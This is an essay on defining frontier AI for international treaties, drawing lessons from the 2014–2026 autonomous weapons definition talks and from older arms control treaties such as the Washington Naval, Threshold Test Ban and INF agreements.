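# Defining frontier AI for international agreements after the autonomous weapons definitional impasse

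## What a treaty definition has to do, and three ways to define frontier AI

Frontier AI commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions in many fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Drafters of an international agreement on frontier AI first have to identify which models it covers. This is harder than identifying ships or warheads because a model is a large file of numbers that runs on commercial hardware, nobody knows its abilities in detail until someone tests it, and one year's leading model has usually fallen behind by the next.

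### A term without an agreed meaning

The term "frontier AI" was in use by mid-2023. In July of that year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined it as highly capable foundation models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The paper was written by 24 researchers, most of them from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, and others still quote its definition. A work it cites used the same term for models that approach or surpass the most capable existing ones and also differ from them in scale, design or mix of abilities.

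So the term has carried two ideas from early on, danger and rank. A leading model may do little harm, and an older model far down the rankings may still be able to help someone make a pathogen. If a treaty defines frontier AI by rank, the older model leaves its scope once enough better ones appear. A definition based on danger would keep that model in scope until society has found some defence against it.

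More than three years later, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, still found no agreed definition. They list definitions based on relative capability, on capability and risk together, on the amount of computation used in training, and on mixtures of these. They also note that some critics regard the whole term as hype that distracts from present harms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by capability and explicitly sets no fixed threshold for training compute. Its definition includes leading models in specialised fields and the agents and robots that developers build on such models. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better. A leading model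 that only designs proteins would therefore count as frontier AI under the World Internet Conference definition but not under Anderljung and colleagues' definition.

### What a definition has to do

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their wording was too loose for binding rules. A binding definition has to meet much stricter demands than one in a research paper.

A treaty definition has to settle whom the rules bind and what they cover. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides the scope of a rule into what it covers, who must obey it, where it applies and when it applies. The parties to a treaty are states, but companies train most frontier models, so the definition also decides which companies each state has to supervise.

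Parties also need to know in advance whether the treaty covers them. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. If a definition applied only to finished models, a developer could spend that much before learning that the run was unlawful, and a government could learn too late that it had broken the treaty. The group therefore asked for a definition that people can also apply to a planned model, based on its data, algorithms and computing budget.

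A treaty definition also works better if it relies on facts that an outsider can observe or demand to see documented, because rival governments will not take each other's word that a model falls outside the rules. The choice between "model" and "system" matters too. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent line between an AI model and the system around it. One of its cases is Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. The Italian data protection authority objected to the way OpenAI had collected training data for the underlying model, but it restricted the service. It lifted the restriction once OpenAI had added disclosures, although the disputed data may have remained embedded in the model. A treaty could leave the same kind of gap if it attaches duties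 to the system when the problem lies in the model, or the reverse.

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the rule has no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that need regulating. Two of Schuett's examples show that one definition can be both. A law covering any system that can achieve goals in the world, a familiar description of AI, would include a harmless game-playing program but miss a driverless car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal. In a treaty, over-inclusion gives a government a reason to stay out, and under-inclusion gives its competitors a way around the rules.

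Schuett adds that legal definitions should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. He derives these criteria from EU and US law but expects them to be useful elsewhere. Precision and flexibility are in tension, and he finds existing definitions of AI flexible but highly vague. He advises lawmakers to stop using the word "AI" to set a rule's scope and instead name the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that cause the risk.

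### The object and the duty

That advice touches on the difference between defining the object and defining the duty, which negotiators often overlook. The object is a category of things, and the duty is what parties must or must not do about some part of that category. In its primer *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, urged states to keep the two apart. It recommended that they first describe the whole category broadly, then pick out the applications that worry them, and only then decide on a policy response. Some states seemed reluctant even to begin, and UNIDIR guessed that this was because a broad description might cast doubt on weapons they already had or would soon have.

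Applied to AI, the advice might produce a treaty that describes frontier AI broadly, asks parties to report every model that fits the description, and bans the release of only those that fail a safety test. A government could accept the broad description without conceding anything about a ban. This is easier to propose than to carry out, because states know that a category they accept now could later be prohibited. UNIDIR itself expected supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to push for whichever definition served their interests.

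### Three approaches

A treaty might require governments to notify each other of frontier models. When a company is about to train a new model, there are three main ways to decide whether it counts as frontier.

With a compute threshold, the drafters write a number into the treaty. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company plans to use three times as much, everyone concerned can know before training starts that the treaty's duty applies. Anderljung and colleagues, who considered a threshold at that level, called the method simple and objective, and noted that developers who can afford so much computing can usually afford to comply as well. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, judged training compute the most suitable metric then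 available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, partly because outsiders can verify it. They also called it an imperfect proxy. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely linked to risk, which is what matters. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models.

A capability test addresses the concern more directly. After a company trains a model, testers measure whether it can, for example, enable a person without expertise to design and synthesise a biological weapon. If it can, the duty applies. However, the test can be run only once the model exists, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no rigorous method could reliably show in advance whether a planned model would have broad and dangerous capabilities. Somebody also has to decide which capabilities count and what level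 of each triggers the duty. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that an expert regulator might keep and revise a list, but warned that it could grow until it overburdened developers.

A functional description defines frontier AI in words, without a numerical threshold. If the treaty covers "the most capable general-purpose AI models", a company has to compare its model with everyone else's to tell whether it is covered. The World Internet Conference's definition also refers to capabilities but names no test for measuring them. Governments have used similar wording in the texts of AI summits. This kind of description does not go out of date, because the frontier it refers to moves with the field. But a company may sincerely believe that its model is not among the most capable while a foreign government believes that it is, and the text would not settle the disagreement.

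### First filter or final trigger

A treaty can use each approach either as a first filter, which picks out models for a closer look, or as the final trigger, which makes the main duty apply. Some invented clauses show the difference.

| Approach | As a first filter | As the final trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Developers report every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and testers then examine the model | The treaty forbids every training run above 10^26 FLOP |
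| Capability test | A model that passes a set score on a short test goes on to a full examination | Developers may not release a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons in a full trial |
| Functional description | Parties report their "most capable" models, and a treaty body chooses some for testing | Safety duties apply to all of the "most capable" models, and the parties argue out which those are |

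Much of the disagreement over compute thresholds is about which column they belong in. Heim and Koessler defend their use in the first. They think crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, whose results should then inform the choice of safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees, and treats thresholds for compute, capability and risk as tools with separate functions that cannot replace one another. It also describes the EU's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk and requires their providers to evaluate them.

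How much error a definition can tolerate depends on whether it serves as a filter or as the final trigger. A filter that catches too many models creates some paperwork and testing for their developers, whereas the same definition used as a final trigger would stop harmless projects. A filter can therefore be over-inclusive, though it still does damage if it lets a dangerous model through unexamined. Anderljung and colleagues expected any definition of frontier AI to catch too much, so they wanted clear exemptions alongside it. They gave the example of a blanket exemption for models below 10^26 FLOP, to spare small companies and academic groups any doubt. That exemption would use compute to exclude models below the threshold, but leave open which models above it count as frontier AI.

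### Why autonomous weapons are the comparison

States have already spent more than a decade arguing over a definition of this kind, for lethal autonomous weapon systems. These are, roughly, weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. UNIDIR found in 2017 that no two of the definitions in circulation were exactly alike. By then, nineteen states had declared support for a pre-emptive ban without agreeing on what it would cover.

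Frontier AI closely resembles autonomous weapons in the respects that matter for drafting. UNIDIR described autonomy as a characteristic, rather than a thing in itself, that engineers could add to any part of almost any weapon. General capability in software is likewise a matter of degree. Both technologies have civilian and military uses and change faster than diplomats work, and some of the states that would have to accept limits on each are leading developers of it. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Frontier models are mostly commercial products, and an AI agreement might not adopt the consensus rule used in the weapons talks, which lets a single government block any decision. Some of the apparent disagreement over definitions in those talks may also be unwillingness to accept rules.

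On 4 September 2026, the expert group in these talks adopted by consensus a report that includes an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, as Aurel Sari recounts in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). On 21 November, the treaty's parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

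### Precise triggers or open terms

A numerical threshold gives parties notice and gives inspectors something to check, but sharp lines also invite evasion. UNIDIR warned that where states understand a technology differently, they have room to follow the letter of a definition but not its spirit. Its example was the exemption of "defensive" weapons, which may be physically identical to offensive ones. A developer could evade a threshold in much the same way by stopping a training run just short of it. Precision also makes agreement harder to reach, since each government can work out exactly what it stands to lose.

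The alternative is constructive ambiguity, wording that negotiators deliberately leave open so that parties who disagree can accept the same text. In the weapons talks, for example, states asked the expert group in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that did not could both accept that phrase, and the work went ahead. Three years later the elements existed, but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, still described the planned instrument as having "no settled legal status". Sari expects any future negotiation to reopen the questions that the agreed description leaves unresolved.

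Drafters can be precise in one part of a treaty and general in another. They could define frontier AI loosely and state the obligations exactly, or define it with a numerical threshold and state the obligations generally. It is harder to judge whether a threshold that goes out of date or a term that each party interprets differently does more damage over the life of an agreement.

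## The autonomous weapons talks: disputed definitions, an agreed description and no treaty

States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and took twelve years to agree on a description of them. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on the subject. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017 and agreed on a description in September 2026. Eleven weeks later, the same states failed to agree to negotiate rules for the weapons they had described. Because the description came first, the talks are a useful test of how much a definition helps states reach a treaty.

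### Five definitions and two existing weapons

Two existing weapons show how far apart the early definitions were. Many warships carry a close-in defence gun, which finds incoming missiles by radar and shoots them down. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, it fires without further approval, though the crew can still stop it. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears. With some models, an operator watches a video feed and picks the target. Others, such as Israel's Harpy, home in on radar signals without an operator choosing the particular radar. Armed forces had both weapons long before 2014, so a definition that leaves them out applies mostly to future weapons.

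US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so "intervention" means human intervention. The gun in automatic mode and the Harpy both meet this definition, whereas a loitering munition whose operator picks the target is semi-autonomous. The directive's text, annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), applies to both categories, including guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". Its strictest requirement, review by senior officials before development and again before fielding, applies to most autonomous weapons but not to supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from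 incoming missiles.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It calls these two tasks critical functions. The definition covers the gun and the Harpy, but the ICRC has never asked for a ban on everything in the category. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and missiles, so a navy could keep its close-in guns.

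British doctrine defined autonomy much more narrowly. Publications on unmanned aircraft from 2011 and 2017 used "autonomous" only for a system that understands "higher-level intent and direction" and can choose its own course of action to bring about the result its commander wants. They classed a machine that follows fixed rules to a predictable outcome as automated. Under this definition, a gun that fires at fast objects on a collision course is not autonomous, and neither is a munition that homes in on radar signals, because they do not understand intent.

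Russia's working definition of an autonomous weapon was a fully autonomous unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. The exception for ordnance appears to exclude loitering munitions, which are themselves ordnance. A ship's gun falls outside the definition because its crew switches it on and supervises it. In 2017 Russia argued that the main problem in discussing autonomous weapons was the lack of working samples.

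China's position paper of April 2018 listed five basic characteristics of autonomous weapons. Such a weapon carries a payload sufficient to kill, works without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. China presented these as a minimum, so a weapon that lacked any one of them would not meet the definition. It is hard to see why an army would want a weapon with all five, since its commanders could not aim it or call it back.

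| Definition | Close-in gun in automatic mode | Loitering munition that hunts radars |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Covered, but exempt from senior review | Covered |
| ICRC | Covered | Covered |
| British doctrine | Not covered, because it follows fixed rules | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Russia | Not covered, because a crew supervises it | Probably not covered, because it is ordnance |
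| China, 2018 | Not covered, because the crew can stop it | Not covered, because it does not learn |

The narrow definitions made it easy for governments to take a strong position. In the same month that China circulated its list, it told the talks that it favoured a ban on the use of such weapons, but a ban on those terms would not have required any country to give up a weapon it had. The British government could likewise promise never to develop autonomous weapons. Britain's definition also has an innocent explanation, since the wording came from drone manuals whose writers wanted to distinguish autonomous aircraft from automated ones. A House of Lords committee nevertheless told the government in 2018 that its definition was out of step with those of most other governments.

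The United States and the ICRC had similar definitions, though they disagreed about almost everything that should follow from them. Both first described a broad category and then attached the heavier duties to part of it, the order UNIDIR recommended in 2017. China moved towards the same arrangement in 2022. It reused its five characteristics, almost unchanged, to describe the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that a treaty should prohibit, and accepted that others, under human control, could be acceptable.

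By the mid-2020s, most participants were using some version of the select-and-engage formula. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls it the predominant view.

 

States had also agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, including one that responsibility cannot pass to machines, without first settling which weapons the principles applied to. In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the more concrete task of formulating the elements of an instrument by consensus.

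### The chair's rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, worked from a draft he called a rolling text, which he revised after each round of talks. The group spent much of its effort on the opening part, on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a revised version on 3 September 2025, further suggestions on 4 September and more thoughts from the chair on critical functions on 5 September.

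The earliest drafts described an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, or if it can be used without loss of life, for example to destroy equipment. The text leaves open later changes to the description and "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

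In June 2026 the chair applied "functionally integrated" to the components instead of the combination, and states were still disputing the phrase in the group's last week. On 31 August, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the US delegate said the phrase "really doesn't work for us". Israel feared that it would cover sources of information outside the weapon, and proposed "integral" components. Russia wanted to be sure that the description covered systems whose sensors, command units and weapons are in separate places. The states disagreed about what counts as part of a weapon, and their positions did not follow the usual split between supporters and opponents of a treaty.

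The argument about lethality followed that split more closely, though not exactly. The United States, India and Israel wanted to add "with lethal force". Russia wanted "causing death to a person", and China wanted the text to state that the systems are designed to kill people. France replied that the law of war does not define lethality. Norway objected that under the Russian wording nobody could tell whether a weapon was covered until someone had fired it and counted the effects. It also argued that intent is hard to prove, because most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that armies can use for several purposes.

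Delegates spent even longer on a sentence that excluded some systems. Under the August draft, a weapon fell outside the category if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target" or a specific group of targets. This was meant to exclude familiar fire-and-forget missiles, which an operator aims at a chosen target. But suppose a commander releases a loitering munition against all the tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Switzerland gave a similar example. If "all the tanks" counts as a specific group, the weapon falls outside the category, even though the munition selects which tank to hit and when. Pakistan called such a munition the paradigm case and warned that the exclusion could remove the systems that had prompted the talks.

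The ICRC proposed writing "group of specific targets", so that naming a whole class would not be enough for the exclusion. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only where people also chose the time and circumstances of the attack, because a munition that searches for one chosen target for days may strike in conditions nobody foresaw at launch. The chair kept his own word order. Norway disliked how the sentences fitted together but accepted them as "constructive ambiguity" that later work could address. Delegations rarely use that term openly about a text still under discussion.

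Norway also argued for starting with a broad definition because states seldom widen an outer limit once they have set it, so it is easier to narrow a definition later, when the rules take shape, than to expand it. Pakistan told the group that the paragraph was "a characterization, not a definition" and need not be watertight, since it prohibited nothing by itself. The states that wanted narrower wording evidently saw more risk in the paragraph.

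### Paragraph 25 and Sari's objections

The group still had no final wording on 3 September, the day before adoption. That morning the chair circulated a revised report and asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone because "we are still doing some thinking on that", according to that day's transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The adopted paragraph, as EJIL: Talk! quotes it, describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that must be "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without its operators intervening. The description no longer includes "functionally integrated", but it now includes loss of life, which the December draft expressly did not require. On 31 August, the United States had asked for three changes to the opening sentence: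 removing "functionally integrated", adding a reference to lethality, and replacing "human" with "human being". It got all three in substance, though the first two are not in the wording it proposed.

The new wording leaves it unclear whether the two test weapons are covered. A close-in gun normally shoots at missiles, so a government could argue that it does not engage targets in a way that results in loss of life. Another government could answer that the gun can kill the pilot of an attacking aircraft, and that this capability is enough. A radar-hunting munition raises the same question because it targets equipment that people often work beside. The December draft had dealt with this in its clause on use without loss of life. India had been willing to accept the deletion of that clause if the main sentence mentioned lethality.

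Delegations' statements the following week do not make clear whether that clause survived, or whether the clause on later modification and exclusions did. Both were still in the draft on 31 August, and Pakistan, Sweden and Norway had all said they valued the second. The report's recommendations keep part of the second clause's effect, because under them states would endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Italy told the preparatory meeting that the description was broad enough to allow further refinement. But the "without prejudice" wording is general, and a party that later wanted to exclude a type of weapon would have a stronger argument from an express clause.

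Aurel Sari's main objection in EJIL: Talk! is to the phrase "operating together". Under the older wording, he argues, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to function. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the system. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same thing and only avoids terms that delegations understand differently. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together while being much more loosely connected than parts designed for a single weapon.

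On Sari's reading, the parts of a networked force that count as the weapon system change from one attack to the next, and nobody can necessarily determine them in advance. Suppose an army links a coastal radar, a surveillance drone, a program that compares their data, and several missile launchers. In one attack, the radar finds the target, the drone confirms it and the nearest launcher fires. In the next, the drone finds the target and another launcher fires, without the radar. The word "capable" widens the scope further, since a sensor might count just because it could contribute. States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, must review the legality of new weapons, and Sari thinks the coastal radar might then need such a review. He does not necessarily consider this breadth a flaw, but finds it unclear whether the group intended it.

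The description is narrow in another way. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that an earlier rolling text would not cover AI systems that only advise people on targets, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The adopted wording also depends on the absence of human intervention. So the same analysis program, with no change to its code, could be outside the category while an officer approves each strike and inside it once the launchers act on its output directly. Drafters of an AI treaty will meet the same problem when they choose between regulating a model and regulating the system around it.

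The draft rules became weaker as the description took shape. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that would have barred states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Earlier drafts had already dropped restrictions limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC complained in August. Switzerland called the revised text a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward.

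AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the outcome as a text "defining" the weapons and a first step towards possible treaty talks. At a preparatory meeting the next week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United States said that consensus on a characterization had "long eluded us" and praised the result as flexible and clear. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

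### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The next decision was up to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets about every five years. Support for a treaty was broad by then. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Those 66 are just over half of the CCW's 128 parties, but the consensus rule requires all of them to agree.

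The main opponents had stated their positions at the preparatory meeting. Russia welcomed the report but said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and it wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies to these weapons and on when states should review modified ones. Austria replied that another mandate to deliberate would not settle anything. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was going to repeat the old discussions.

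The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) describes Russia as holding up proceedings during this dispute. Løvold, who followed the week in Geneva, reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday evening, the key words were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. The draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

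On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate". According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was or how it would fit under the CCW, which is already a framework with protocols. After a few hours the idea gave way to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to the same instrument without that presumption.

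At around two in the morning the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold openly favours a treaty and the last sessions were closed, so his account of who objected to which word is less certain than the result. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, also attributes the collapse to Russian objections and gives the same final wording.

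Work on the instrument will continue until 2028. The expert group is to recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The group also decides by consensus, so a state that opposes a binding protocol can block a recommendation for one.

### Did the missing definition cause the stalemate?

One explanation for the long stalemate is that states could not write rules because they could not agree on how to describe the weapons. If so, once they agreed on a description, states that had held back for lack of clarity should have become more willing to negotiate, and any remaining objections should have been mostly about which weapons the rules would cover.

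Another explanation is that governments disagreed about whether to accept limits at all, and used the debate over definitions to pursue that disagreement. The consensus rule then let a small minority hold up everyone else. If so, states keen to preserve their freedom would prefer narrow definitions. They would accept a description once it committed them to little, then raise other objections when the talks turned to binding rules.

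The events of 2026 fit the second explanation better. Russia and the United States accepted the description in September, then in November resisted commitments that might have followed from it. Løvold describes the November dispute as one over the terms "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and does not mention paragraph 25 as part of it. The United States did not include the description in its September list of unfinished business either.

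Delegations were able to agree on the description in September partly because it had no immediate legal consequences. Turkey insisted that the elements were a non-binding technical reference and should not prejudge any later instrument. Portugal observed on 3 September that there was more room for flexibility because the group was not negotiating a treaty. The removal of the paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons had also just eliminated some of the possible consequences.

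Interests do not explain every position on the definition. Løvold does not name China or India among the states that blocked negotiations, though both asked for lethality to be included, as Russia and the United States did. Russia and Israel both wanted lethality in the text but disagreed on whether scattered components belong to the weapon. Pakistan has serious security concerns but argued for a broad category and for negotiations. Some of the disagreement arose because it was hard to say where a weapon begins and ends, and Sari's objections suggest that it still is.

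Defenders of the first explanation can therefore argue that paragraph 25 is not the definition the talks were missing, because states agreed to it by leaving the hardest questions open. They can also argue that a description precise enough to settle the status of the close-in gun might have reassured doubtful governments. The record does not rule this out. But the governments that stopped the negotiations did not ask for such a description as a condition of going ahead, and Russia's stated objection to new restrictions would apply however precisely the text described the weapons.

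One case also cannot separate the effect of interests from the effect of the voting rule. A majority vote might have produced a mandate in November and perhaps a treaty by 2028, but without Russia and the United States as parties. The CCW's record does not show whether such a treaty would have restrained them. Eleven weeks is also a short time for a definition to change policy, and Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The agreed description may still save time if those instructions change.

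The most useful evidence for frontier AI is that states accepted a description of autonomous weapons while explicitly leaving its legal consequences open. If an AI summit agreed on a definition of frontier AI under similar conditions, that would be worthwhile because later negotiators could start from it. But it would not show that the same governments would accept the definition as the trigger for a binding duty. Acceptance is most doubtful among governments whose companies train the models, since they would have the most to lose from a broad definition.

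## Arms treaties that drew the line by number, list or purpose

Older arms treaties attached binding duties to their definitions from the start, so their histories show how a definition holds up once governments could gain by evading it. Some set a number, such as a ship's tonnage or a missile's range. Others banned weapons based on the purpose of making or keeping them, and one relied heavily on a list of exceptions.

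### Tonnage and guns

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a battleship race between the United States, Britain and Japan, and also limited France and Italy. The text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), defined a new capital ship as any new warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. New capital ships could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches, and the treaty fixed the total tonnage of capital ships for each country.

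A ship's displacement depends on what is aboard, so the five governments also had to agree on how to measure it. They counted the crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers, so navies that needed long range did not have to give up armour to carry more fuel. Each government reported the displacement and main dimensions of its new capital ships and carriers, but nobody inspected the ships. A foreign naval attaché might estimate a ship's length from the quay but could not measure its displacement.

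Navies built cruisers up to the treaty limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The history blog Naval Gazing (2018) traces that limit to an existing British class, the Hawkins, and notes that it soon became the standard design for "treaty cruisers". The drafters defined aircraft carriers by purpose, as ships designed exclusively to carry aircraft. They also capped carriers' guns, so that nobody could add a flight deck to a battleship and call it a carrier.

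Some navies exploited the treaty's wording. The US Navy built two carriers under an exception that allowed 33,000 tons, then claimed 3,000 more under a clause meant for adding protection to existing ships. Other navies misreported their ships' tonnage. Italy's Zara-class cruisers, for example, exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons. A follow-up treaty in 1930 exempted warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan put so many weapons on torpedo boats just under that limit that one, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934.

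The Washington Naval Treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 because Japan had given notice two years earlier, as the text allowed. Tonnage was still a fair measure of a warship's power at the time.

### A limit that outsiders had to estimate

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) recalls that negotiators left the number blank in the text. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how it was settled at the two leaders' summit in Moscow. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 at the summit. Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary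 would accept nothing lower.

Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three levels, so van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was chosen mainly because it disturbed the US weapons programme least. The limit did not take effect until 1976. Before then, the United States tested warheads well above it, and a laboratory director later testified that the results were enough to certify the country's next generation of strategic weapons.

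The dispute that followed was about measurement. Analysts averaged the strength of an explosion's seismic waves across many stations and converted it into a yield with a formula of this form:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the seismic magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B come from earlier explosions of known yield, and the correction allows for local geology. The United States had derived its formula largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so the uncorrected formula overestimated the yield of Soviet tests. A 1965 US test in Alaska had already exposed the problem, since the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

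In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that estimates of Soviet yields needed correcting, but as a precaution they recommended only about half the correction the data indicated. The United States then accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on the neglect of geology. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, add that the Soviet results as a whole were consistent with observing the limit.

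Critics also emphasised the random error. US methods had an uncertainty of a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or below, and a cheating government could not choose the direction of the error. Combining three independent seismic methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, would have reduced the factor to about 1.5. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported that sceptics thought the factor-of-two uncertainty made the treaty basically unverifiable. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, observed that calling a treaty verifiable or unverifiable requires first judging how much risk is acceptable.

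Two of the solutions that Ifft, a US negotiator, describes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* deserve copying. Because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. They also needed a rule for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used for digging and mining. They counted any explosion inside a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful, so nobody had to prove intent. Peaceful explosions came under a companion treaty with the same limit for each blast.

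The treaty entered into force in 1990 and allowed each party to measure the other's larger tests on site. By then more accurate missiles had made high-yield warheads less important, so the limit mattered less than it had in 1974.

### Range and payload

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and each sent inspectors to the other's sites until 2001. The treaty listed existing missiles by name, so the range limits mattered mostly for new ones. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests, and a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out.

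Other countries can observe a test flight, which makes tested range a convenient measure, but the owner decides how far to fly the missile. Russia launched one new missile from Plesetsk to the Kura range in Kamchatka, far enough to count as intercontinental. Dvorkin (2013), a retired Russian general, argued that this flight disproved claims of a violation. US officials quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington* believed Russia had labelled an intermediate-range missile as intercontinental to escape the ban. Both could be right, since a missile's classification under the rule depended only on its longest test flight.

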